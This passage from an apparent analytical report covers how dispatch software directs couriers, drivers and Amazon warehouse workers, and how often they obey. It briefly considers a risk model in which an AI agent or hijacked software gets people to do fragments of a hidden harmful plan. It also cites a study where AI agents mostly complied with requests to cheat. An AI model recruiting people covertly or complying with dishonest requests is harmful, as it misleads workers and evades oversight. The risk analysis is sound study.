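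DoorDash makes the business responsible for having safeguards that keep banned goods out of its deliveries. A courier who collects a sealed bag can't easily check its contents. The rules work best against a requester with a company and an account to lose, and would do less to stop someone who had taken control of an approved business's software, at least until the business or DoorDash noticed.

### The open doors in Atlanta

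In February 2026 a DoorDash courier posted a screenshot on Reddit of a job offer in downtown Atlanta. The job was to close the door of a car belonging to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The car was less than a mile away and the job involved no pick-up or delivery, according to Villpress, a technology news site. Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors* reports that the pay was a guaranteed $6.25, plus $5 once the courier had verified completion.

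The two companies confirmed that the offer was part of a pilot programme that had started earlier in the year. Waymo's Jaguar cars drive themselves, but their doors have no motors, and for safety reasons a car will not move until every door is fully shut. If a passenger leaves one open, the car can end up blocking traffic. In a joint statement quoted in 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*, the companies called this a "rare event" and said the pilot notified nearby Dashers when it happened.

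Waymo was already paying for the same job in Los Angeles through Honk, an app that tow-truck companies use to find work. *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It's Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors* (Dnistran, 2025) cites a Washington Post report that Waymo paid $20 to $24 per job. Cesar Marenco, who owns a towing company in nearby Inglewood, told the Post that he did up to three Waymo jobs a week and had recently freed one car by removing a seat belt caught in its rear door. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026), which also cites the Post, reports that workers sometimes spent up to an hour looking for the car.

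The Atlanta pilot could get help to a car quickly because DoorDash already had couriers all over the city and knew where they were. Someone less than a mile away could reach the car in a few minutes. Waymo's cars needed the helping hands that Munkittrick wrote about, and the company got them by offering $11.25 through an app people already used to find work.

DoorDash got couriers to close Waymo's doors without much of a threat. Briefly's *Waymo is giving DoorDash drivers money to help shut the doors*, a news summary, reports that couriers could decline without affecting their acceptance rate. The offer relied instead on payment, 44% of which depended on proof that the door was closed. That may be enough for a small job close by, especially if the software can offer it to someone else.

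It is not public whether a person at Waymo or an automatic trigger placed the order. The joint statement doesn't specify, and in a report from WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, DoorDash explains only that Waymo will alert a driver in the area. An automatic order would be technically easy, since the car already detects that a door is open. If Waymo's staff review each case first, the pilot is a faster version of phoning for roadside assistance. Otherwise, a machine can summon a person to do something it physically cannot do, without anyone deciding that this particular car needs help.

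Even an automatic order would depend on decisions that people had already made. DoorDash and Waymo had agreed on the task, which a standard Drive request would not have covered because those requests are for goods that a courier collects and delivers. In October 2025 the companies had also announced a service in Phoenix in which Waymo's cars would deliver DoorDash orders, using a platform that DoorDash built to coordinate couriers, robots, drones and Waymo's cars (DoorDash, 2025). An outsider with ordinary API access could not add door-closing to the available jobs. They could put the request in the instructions for a normal delivery, but the courier might well ignore it.

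The courier in Atlanta also knew who wanted the door closed and could easily guess why. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a company can use dispatch software to get people to do what its machines can't, but not that couriers would do the same for an unknown requester or for a purpose hidden from them.

It is unclear whether the pilot is still running, because the public statements about it date from February. Waymo was apparently still operating in Atlanta in August 2026. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a union representing Uber and Lyft drivers there complained that month that Waymo's cars were lowering their pay. Waymo may eventually stop needing help with its doors. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min) reports that the companies expect future Waymo vehicles to close their own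 doors, although they have not given a date. Dnistran adds that the robotaxis Waymo is developing with the Chinese carmaker Zeekr have automatic doors like those on a minivan.

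## Amazon warehouses: instructions item by item, and measurement by the second

Someone picking items in an Amazon warehouse can't decline a task and wait for another, as a DoorDash courier can, because Amazon is their employer and the screen shows instructions rather than offers. The tasks are also much shorter. A drive across town may take twenty minutes, but a fast picker handles an item in about ten seconds, and then the next instruction appears.

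Much of the public detail about this work comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the committee's majority staff under its then chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders. Over 18 months, the staff heard from nearly 500 current and former workers, held 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon supplied 285 documents and gave tours of two sites. People who volunteer for an inquiry into injuries are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so the interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how common any experience is.

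### One order through a robotic warehouse

Suppose a shopper orders a phone charger and a book. Amazon's software chooses a warehouse that stocks both and can deliver in time. In a robotic warehouse, the goods sit in tall containers divided into small bins, and each container rests on a flat robot that looks like a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The software selects a container that holds the charger and assigns it to a workstation, and the robot carries it there.

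A screen at the workstation shows the picker what to take and which bin it is in, and at some stations a light also marks the bin. The picker takes the charger, scans it and puts it in a plastic tote that goes to the packers. Then the next instruction appears. Containers often arrive back to back, so the picker may have little or no wait.

Packing can be just as tightly scripted. One former worker near St. Louis showed the committee's staff a card that gave a time in seconds for every part of the job. When an order appeared on her screen, she had to tape up a box, fetch the items, scan each one, add bubble wrap, close and label the box, and put it on the conveyor. The card allowed 37 seconds for all of this. She said the time was the same whether the box held one item or thirty.

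A scan confirms that the worker has the right item and records when they handled it. Checking is therefore part of the task, and it happens every few seconds rather than once at the end of a delivery.

Workers don't choose the item, the container or the order of tasks. They mainly decide how to do each task, such as how far to bend, whether to fetch a ladder and whether to ask for help with a heavy box. Getting a ladder or help takes time, and workers told the committee's staff that they regularly skipped ladders and lifted heavy items alone to keep up.

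Software can also make the work easier on the body. Amazon says its algorithms direct people to pick and store products between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%.

### What Amazon measures

Amazon uses several measures for people who work at a computer or with a scanner. The targets vary with the building, the job and the season. The examples come from interviews with workers and from Amazon's records.

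| Measure | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items or packages handled per hour | Targets of up to 350 items stored, 450 items picked or 600 small packages sealed |
| Takt time | Average number of seconds between scans | Targets of 13 seconds for one worker and 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged off without a valid reason, once it totals 30 minutes, or time logged on but inactive | A written warning for 34 minutes |
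| Time off task | Shifts with more than an hour of unknown idle time | – |
| Quality errors | Mistakes such as scanning the wrong item | One site projected the names of the people with the most errors on a large screen |

At 600 packages an hour, a worker seals one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Some workers can watch their rate change as they work. A manager messaged one packer that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked eighth out of 63 people.

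In 2022, Amazon called it a "misconception" that it had quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says it does have performance expectations, but bases them on what the team at each site is achieving that week and adjusts them for factors such as the season. It says the vast majority of employees meet them. The committee's staff call this wordplay, and they have a photograph of a warehouse whiteboard with targets of 250 and 600 packages an hour. Workers who can receive a warning for missing a target have good reason to treat it as a fixed quota, even if it changes from week to week.

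### From a low number to a warning

Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. It told the Senate HELP Committee that this applies only to entry-level staff in eligible jobs who have worked at least 160 hours in total and at least five that week. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says this rarely happens.

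Under a rule like this, there is always a slowest 5%, and if everyone worked faster to avoid it, the cut-off would rise too. In 2020, however, Amazon's rule applied only to workers whose rate was also no more than half the expected rate. That would protect most people who were only slightly slower than their colleagues. The committee's staff could not establish whether this condition still applied in 2024.

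Software also directs some of the supervisors' work. At several sites, a program called Apollo gives junior managers a list of workers to audit that day and prompts them to ask each worker for their target and current rate. For one storage job, the correct answers were 250 items an hour and 12 seconds between scans, although 12 seconds an item works out at 300 an hour. Another audit asks whether the worker reads the screen in less than a second. Two junior managers said their own bosses pressured them to complete these audits, so the software's instructions reach workers through supervisors as well as screens.

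A manager can decide how much of the idle time recorded by the software to excuse. In December 2023, an employee at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, received a written warning after software recorded 48 minutes of idle time between 7:30 am and 12:10 pm. The employee explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued the warning for the other 34.

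That decision can come late. Amazon's records include two cases in which the conversation about discipline took place more than ten days after the idle time, when a worker may struggle to remember what happened. One worker told the committee's staff that she carried a notebook to record her time in case anyone questioned it.

Amazon also uses rewards. Many workstations have games in which people progress by working faster, and Apollo told one manager that players became 20% more productive over time. Amazon says the games are optional and denies that it intends them to make people work faster. Some sites have held "power hours" with prizes for speed, although company policy bans such prizes.

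### The dismissals in Baltimore

In 2019 Colin Lecher of The Verge, a technology news site, published documents from a labour dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In one of them, a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed hundreds of people there for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon put the number at about 300 full-time workers, at a site that employed roughly 2,500. That is about 12% of the headcount in just over a year, though the share of everyone who worked there during that period would be smaller because new people kept replacing those who left.

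The lawyer's letter also described how Amazon's system tracked each person's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations, without input from supervisors. Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the system, and later denied that it dismissed employees automatically.

These accounts can both be true if the software started the dismissal process and a supervisor could stop it. But under that arrangement, a worker whose supervisor is busy or indifferent loses their job, whereas they would keep it if the supervisor had to decide to dismiss them. How much human control there was in Baltimore therefore depends on how often supervisors used the override.

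### The French fine and the appeal

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million on 27 December 2023. As the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains, the authority accepted that Amazon could use scanners to run its warehouses but considered three of the measures illegal:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if someone storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
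- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

Critics accuse Amazon of pushing people to hurry, but the fast-scan alert is for scanning so fast that items can go in the wrong place. Supervisors could also see an employee's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the last hour, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Amazon monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners.

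The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every interruption and that the system kept them under continuous pressure. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data on every worker for 31 days, arguing that supervisors could already see problems as they happened and that weekly summaries would be enough for training and appraisal. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon promised in response to switch off the fast-scan alert and raise the threshold for idle-time warnings from 10 to 30 minutes.

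Amazon appealed. On 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that all three measures were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of European court decisions. But the court agreed with the CNIL that keeping the data for 31 days was unlawful.

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives more of the court's reasoning. The judges found that the fast-scan alert existed to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. The idle-time measure began only after ten consecutive minutes without a scan. They also interpreted latency more narrowly than the CNIL had, as a check on activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

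Under the ruling, Amazon can still time its French workers closely, but it can't keep all the results for so long without a good reason. Neither the CNIL nor the court questioned whether software should assign the tasks.

### Pace and injuries

The Senate committee's staff argue that Amazon's pace of work injures people. They start with recordable injuries, which are mostly those that need more than first aid. Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 of these per 100 full-time workers in 2023, over 30% more than the industry average. Because Amazon is large enough to raise that average, the staff also compared it with all other warehouses combined. Amazon's rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023.

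Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own warehouses of that size average 1,400. In 2023, large warehouses averaged 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, still below Amazon's figure. Amazon also ran 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so the average is based largely on its own data.

Amazon also points out that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries became faster. It argues that the rate should have risen if speed caused injuries. The committee's staff reply that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. Faster delivery is also a poor guide to how fast people in the warehouses were working, since Amazon itself says deliveries became faster mainly because it moved products closer to customers and removed steps from the journey.

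Amazon's internal research provides more direct evidence than injury totals on whether pace causes injuries. The totals can't show this because Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in many ways. In 2020 a team working on Project Soteria studied about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to find out why injuries had fallen so sharply at the start of the pandemic. That March, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for low speed and given them unlimited unpaid time off. The researchers tested 42 possible factors and concluded that the pause in discipline had helped to reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury.

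The team asked to keep the pause in place while it continued its research, and senior managers refused. They wanted ways to reduce injuries without harming productivity or on-time delivery, according to a Soteria document from August 2020. Amazon restarted speed-related discipline that October, at first for the slowest 3% and later for the slowest 5%.

Two years later, Soteria researchers proposed a trial that would leave a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a worker. Amazon had asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the Soteria team's work. Core AI disputed that speed caused injuries and found that faster workers had fewer injuries. It suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty". It recommended against the trial, and Amazon did not go ahead with it.

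Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. Someone with a sore back may slow down, receive a warning for it and then report the injury. In Soteria's data this could look as if the warning had contributed to the injury, and in Core AI's as if slow workers were naturally frail. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and had no data on their targets, so it could not test whether a high target made people rush.

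Another internal study, Project Elderwand, examined the risk to pickers' backs. It set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, and estimated that keeping to it would cut the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%. The average picker made 2,398 picks a shift, and at some sites the number exceeded 3,000. The researchers proposed that the software enforce the limit by withholding tasks from anyone working too fast and telling them to rest.

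Amazon says a pilot showed that this was ineffective. But an Amazon witness in a Washington state case explained that the software had failed to enforce the limit, so the pilot couldn't show whether enforcing it would reduce injuries. The researchers had also warned beforehand that the pilot would be too small to measure injuries.

In a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse, pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job had 50% fewer muscle and joint disorders. Their average rate fell at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. Amazon has since said publicly that it uses some job rotation, though the committee's staff found no evidence that the trial led to this.

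Amazon's best evidence against the committee is the Washington case. State inspectors had accused the company of endangering workers through the physical demands of their jobs. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria's flaws, a judge cancelled the citations and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling seriously weakens the claim that regulators have proved the link, but it doesn't establish that the pace was safe.

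On balance, the evidence that pace contributes to injuries is fairly strong, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Soteria and Elderwand also show that Amazon could use the same software to slow people down. The software can put gaps between containers or stop issuing tasks, so the pace of work depends on the goal the operator sets.

### AI for the robots and for the managers

In mid-2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its warehouse robots, and said it would make their travel 10% more efficient. The company had just deployed its millionth robot. Amazon calls DeepFleet a generative AI foundation model, but unlike the models behind chatbots, it learned from records of robot movements rather than from text. DeepFleet instructs robots, but it could still affect the people at the workstations, because a robot that arrives sooner leaves them less time to rest between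 containers.

Project Eluna, which Amazon announced in October 2025, is closer to the autonomous agents that worry Amodei. Amazon describes it as an agentic AI system for warehouse floor managers. It combines live and historical data from the building, predicts where work will pile up and recommends what to do. A manager can ask it in ordinary language where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon planned to pilot it at a warehouse in Tennessee during that year's holiday season, starting with package sorting.

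As Amazon describes these systems, no language model instructs warehouse workers directly. Conventional software tells the picker which item to take, DeepFleet directs robots, and Eluna advises a manager, who decides whether to move anyone. The manager's decision could become a formality if the advice is usually good and disagreeing with it takes time. Junior managers already work through Apollo's list of audits because their bosses check the results. If Amazon judged managers by how closely they followed Eluna's recommendations, those recommendations would in practice be instructions, even though a manager still passed them on.

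### Refusing a task in a warehouse

A warehouse worker who ignores an item on the screen is failing to do their job. They can raise a problem with a supervisor, but if they skip every awkward item, their rate falls and their idle time rises. Amazon can therefore expect the person at the station to do a particular task, so it needs fewer spare workers than Uber to get it done.

In other respects warehouse workers are less alone, because they can ask a supervisor to excuse lost time and compare targets with the people around them. Amazon says employees can report hazards through an app called Dragonfly, and that it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from the app in 2023. The Senate HELP Committee lists organising campaigns by workers in New York, Kentucky, Florida, Alabama and Missouri, and in 2024 the Amazon Labor Union voted to join the Teamsters, one of the largest American unions.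 By the end of that year, four states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to disclose their quotas.

Warehouse workers know little about why they are doing a task, though they can see the product, unlike a courier with a sealed bag. A picker who takes a phone charger from its bin doesn't need to know who ordered it, or that the same customer ordered a book, which another picker may handle. If a customer bought several ordinary products for a harmful purpose, the pickers would have almost no chance of noticing, and a packer who saw them all together might not notice either.

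Anyone with an account and a means of payment, including a program, can set this work in motion, but only by ordering something that Amazon sells. They can't choose the worker, change the instructions on the screen or ask for a different physical task. An outsider would have to take control of Amazon's software to do that, and the strange instructions would then appear in front of people who work side by side, with a supervisor nearby.

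## How far workers do what the software says

Workers can comply with dispatch software in one respect and not in another, which makes it hard to test the claim, common in writing about these systems, that they rarely question it. A driver may accept a trip and then ignore the suggested route. A courier may follow an instruction even when it means riding through a red light, and still refuse a task that seems unethical. Researchers have measured how often people accept tasks and follow detailed instructions such as routes. They know less about how people respond to dangerous instructions, and most of what they know about unethical ones comes from experiments rather than real platforms.

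### Accepting the task

*Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (Tu, Khaloei and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of drivers waiting for passengers at Seattle's airport in August and September 2021. The 181 drivers in the final sample said they had rejected an average of 5.9% of requests in the previous week, and 32% said they had accepted every one.

The drivers said they accepted so many trips because rejecting too many could lower their ratings, stop their offers for up to 15 minutes, or get them deactivated. Driving was their main source of income, and they could not make a profit if they turned down a lot of work. They also had only about five seconds to decide, and the app told them little about the trip.

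The true rejection rate may have been higher. Many drivers worried that Uber or Lyft would use their answers against them, and two of their most common questions were what the study was for and whether the researchers worked for the companies. The same drivers rejected 24% of imaginary trips shown to them on an iPad, with no penalty for refusing. The two rates are not directly comparable, because some of the imaginary trips were deliberately unattractive. But the drivers were clearly judging what they were offered, since they were keener on trips with surge pay, trips of over 45 minutes and passengers with good ratings, and less keen on shared rides and distant pick-ups.

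California shows what can happen when drivers can refuse trips without being punished. In January 2020, Uber changed its app there in response to a new state employment law. Drivers could quickly see what each ride would pay, and Uber stopped punishing them for rejecting trips (Fortune, 2020). More than a year later, Uber told the San Francisco Chronicle that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80% of their requests, according to FOX Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Verdict adds that roughly a fifth of would-be passengers could not find a ride, seven times as many as before, and that the share of airport rides completed each week in San Francisco and Los Angeles fell by 60%.

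Uber published these figures while it was considering taking the new freedoms away, and during a pandemic that had made drivers scarce, so the rule change probably doesn't explain all of the effect. Even so, someone who turns down four offers out of five is questioning the software. The Seattle drivers, working in the same industry in the same year, reported accepting nearly everything. The figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that acceptance depends much more on the platform's rules than on any general willingness to obey an app.

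Uber soon began penalizing drivers for refusing trips again. The Markup (2021) reported that by June 2021 Uber was showing trip details in California only to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten offers. A spokesperson said that declined trips had contributed to 56% longer pick-up times. Drivers who refused too many offers kept their accounts but lost the information they needed to choose trips well. Other platforms use rewards. TaxiPoint, a trade site, notes that a high acceptance rate can give drivers priority in queues and steadier work if the platform includes it in its scoring.

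How much a driver loses by refusing also depends on what other work is available. *Dependence and non-intervention* (Oppegaard, 2026) is a study of taxi drivers in Oslo, who can work through several platforms and also find passengers without one. No single app could cut off their income, so the drivers did not necessarily feel controlled by the platforms' algorithms, even though these were opaque, unpredictable and closed to negotiation.

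Even if every driver accepted only one offer in five, a dispatch system that tried ten drivers in turn would find a driver 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But there may not be ten drivers nearby, and each offer takes time. *Ride Acceptance Behaviour Investigation of Ride-sourcing Drivers Through Agent-based Simulation* (2023) cites research from 2018 in which about 40% of ride requests got no response from any driver. The high trip totals that platforms publish exclude requests that no driver accepted.

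### Following the details

Workers who have accepted a task still decide how closely to follow the instructions. In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order, so as to leave as little empty space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) summarises the results and reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to larger boxes and that packing time went up by 50%.

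The researchers suggested that packers sometimes switched boxes because they had information the software lacked and found a better solution, and sometimes because they were unable or unwilling to pack as precisely as the software's plan required. Larger boxes use more material, so Alibaba had a reason to reduce the switching.

The researchers changed the instructions rather than pressing the packers to obey them. They used machine learning to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. From 27 August to 9 September 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or new software in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages under the old software and 23.8%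 under the new. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%.

Packers overruled the software on 5.8% of packages overall, but on nearly 30% of the awkward ones. They mostly complied because most of the instructions were reasonable, and when an instruction wasn't, they often ignored it. Each worker handled about 1,000 packages in the two weeks, so a typical packer would have overruled the software about 60 times. But these were all decisions about how to pack a box, and a packer who makes them carefully may still not think about who the package is for.

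Another experiment at Alibaba tested whether warehouse pickers work differently when they think that software, rather than a person, has assigned their work. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which ran for 15 days. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the design. The 50 workers were paid by the hour, and a typical picking list had about 20 items. Half of the workers got their lists from a person who seemed to have a say in who did what. The other half scanned a bar code and got their lists from a machine. In fact, an algorithm assigned the work in both groups by the same rule.

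The workers who thought an algorithm was in charge rated the process 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer, a large difference, and picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The gains were largest among people who cared most about fairness at work. Fifty people is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, but a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results. A likely reason for the higher fairness ratings is that a machine seems to treat everyone alike, while a manager handing out lists might have favourites.

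The result counts against the expectation that workers will resist software simply because it is software. It also shows that workers may know little about where their instructions come from. Half of the pickers believed that a person was choosing their lists, and nothing in the work gave them reason to doubt it.

Other research is less favourable to algorithms. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases from either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while adding a suggested completion date raised it by about 4 points. These results don't conflict with those from Alibaba, because that experiment changed only who appeared to be deciding, while this one changed who got which case. *Experimental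 Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether AI management helps or hurts productivity, and attributes part of the disagreement to the difficulty of simulating AI management in a laboratory.

Some Amazon warehouse managers have also bypassed staffing software they thought was wrong, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter summary. They complained that it recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages and pulled workers away from urgent areas. Amazon planned to make them comply, and one of its planning documents called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism".

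### Small choices and collective workarounds

Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that such choices help keep people working. *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (Cameron, 2024) describes how ride-hailing apps secure drivers' consent through "constant and confined choices". By consent, Cameron means active and even enthusiastic participation, not just obedience. She told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. The driver makes small but real choices about whether to take a ride, which route to follow, whether to talk to the passenger and how to rate them.

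Cameron found that some drivers mostly went along with the app's suggestions, hoping to benefit, while others tried to manipulate the system, for instance by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Both groups came to see themselves as skilled, and both stayed online, as the company wanted. Drivers who spent an evening trying to outwit Uber could therefore still carry as many of its passengers as a full evening's work allowed.

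The choices are also narrow. Drivers decide which trips to take, when and for how much, but the app gives them no say in whether a trip ought to happen. People can therefore feel in control of their work while leaving its purpose entirely to someone else.

Martin Adam, who co-wrote *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a different study of Uber drivers, is more cautious about calling this consent. In the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss*, he points out that some drivers don't resist because they lack the means to. Resisting is easier for someone who understands the algorithm, can switch to another platform or belongs to a network of drivers. The study drew on 22 interviews with 18 drivers and about 980,000 forum posts, among other sources. Its appendix criticises Cameron's research for implicitly assuming that every driver can use the same tactics.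 A driver who enjoys the work and one who depends on the income may have identical acceptance rates, but the second has more to lose by refusing a task they think is harmful.

Drivers can also work together against the software. In 2019, groups of 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush in a parking lot at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, according to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. With fewer drivers available, the software raised the price, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said they did this five minutes before a plane landed and gained $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Lyft responded that it would deactivate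 drivers who tampered with its prices.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* reports that Uber drivers studied by Emma McDaid used similar methods. They switched the app on and off to confuse the algorithm and phoned customers for information the app didn't show. Some met for coffee to share advice. Platforms often close a loophole once they find it, and drivers then look for another, in what Adam calls a cat-and-mouse game.

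In ordinary work, drivers often question the software, mainly about money, contrary to the common claim that workers don't. They can do this together because they share a grievance and know where to find one another. People who each carried out one small part of a hidden plan would have neither advantage, because they wouldn't know the other parts existed.

### Obeying when it is dangerous

Food-delivery riders in China have taken serious physical risks to meet deadlines set by dispatch software. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into Meituan and Ele.me, then the country's two dominant platforms. The manager of a delivery station told the magazine that Meituan's time limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders lost money when they were late, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against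 the traffic. Some said that the app's suggested routes included stretches where they would have to ride the wrong way.

Riders who broke traffic rules to save time could make later deadlines shorter. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that riders who hurried gave the system records of faster deliveries, which the software used to estimate how fast deliveries could be made. Short deadlines and fines led riders to run red lights without anyone ordering them to.

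The magazine also cited police figures from Shanghai, where a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. The figures show that riders took these risks in an obviously dangerous job, but not how many of those killed or injured were rushing to meet a deadline.

The article caused a public outcry, and both companies responded within a day. Ele.me said it would add a button to let customers give their rider an extra five or ten minutes. Many people objected that this made customers responsible for a problem the company had created. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway and longer limits in bad weather.

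In July 2021 seven Chinese government departments told delivery platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax their time limits. That September, Meituan published an explanation of how it estimated delivery times. From March 2022, national rules on recommendation algorithms required companies that schedule work with them to protect workers' pay, rest and other rights. In late 2024 China's internet regulator began a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms, including in delivery work, and Meituan said it would phase out fines for lateness by the end of 2025. Even without those fines, riders paid per delivery have a reason to hurry.

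Ride-hailing drivers in several countries have said that they accepted trips they thought unsafe to protect their accounts, and Amazon workers have described not using ladders so they could keep up their rates. *Ride-Hail Drivers, Taxi Drivers and Multiple Jobholders* (2024) found that, in a sample of 191 people, those who combined ride-hailing with taxi driving and other jobs were more likely to take risks, such as breaking road safety rules, than those who did only one kind of driving. The researchers expected this because people who combine jobs in this way tend to have insecure incomes and erratic hours. Having several sources of work made drivers in Oslo more independent, but it may make people less independent if they need all of those sources to pay the rent.

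The Chinese case shows that people will accept considerable danger when pay and penalties push them towards it, even if they know the risk and resent the system. But the danger was mainly to the riders, who could tell themselves each time that running the red light would be fine. The case isn't good evidence that they would deliberately hurt somebody else.

### Obeying when it is wrong

A platform's acceptance figures don't record whether a worker thought a task was wrong, so researchers have turned to experiments. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott report four, with 1,701 participants in total, in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2023). People were less likely to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The researchers attribute this partly to how much of a mind people thought the supervisor had. They tested this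 by comparing two AI supervisors that differed in this respect, and then two human ones. The effect also appeared in a final experiment with real incentives.

*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports that people were also less inclined to follow moral advice when it came from an AI supervisor. The finding comes from six experiments based on imagined situations, with 1,642 participants. People may give less weight to an AI supervisor's moral guidance whether it is good or bad, rather than resisting harmful orders in particular.

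The difference disappears when morality isn't involved. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans each saw 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, which vanished at a rate of one per second. They could press a button at any time to keep the rest. They were given a pointless rule, which was to wait until a minus sign on the screen became a plus. This took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody. The rule was followed by 64.3% of participants when they learned that ChatGPT had chosen it, and by 63.9% when they learned that another person had.

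Participants therefore followed a rule from an AI as readily as one from a stranger, at least when following it harmed nobody but themselves. Nearly two-thirds followed the rule even though they had no employer and no rating or account to lose. On a real platform, pay and penalties would give workers further reasons to comply.

Leib, Köbis and Rilke (2024) found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether an AI or a human had written it, and that telling people the source made no difference. This fits poorly with Lanz and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a supervisor's order prompts people to consider whether to obey, while advice can give them an excuse for something they were already tempted to do.

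People refuse some plainly dishonest instructions, even when they would earn more by complying. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants instructed human or AI agents to do a task for them, and some asked for outright cheating. The AI agents overwhelmingly complied, while the human agents were much more likely to refuse and act honestly. In ordinary workplaces, Spector writes in *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions*, some employees complied with unethical requests from their supervisors but many did not. Having to work through people may therefore be an obstacle for a dishonest requester, human or AI.

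There are two problems with applying these experiments to dispatch systems. The participants could see that the instruction was unethical, but a courier carrying a sealed bag usually can't tell whether the delivery is. In the studies that compared AI with human supervisors, participants also knew which one was instructing them. A courier may not know that an AI agent placed the order, in which case any reluctance to obey an AI wouldn't affect whether they deliver it.

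### From ordinary tasks to harmful ones

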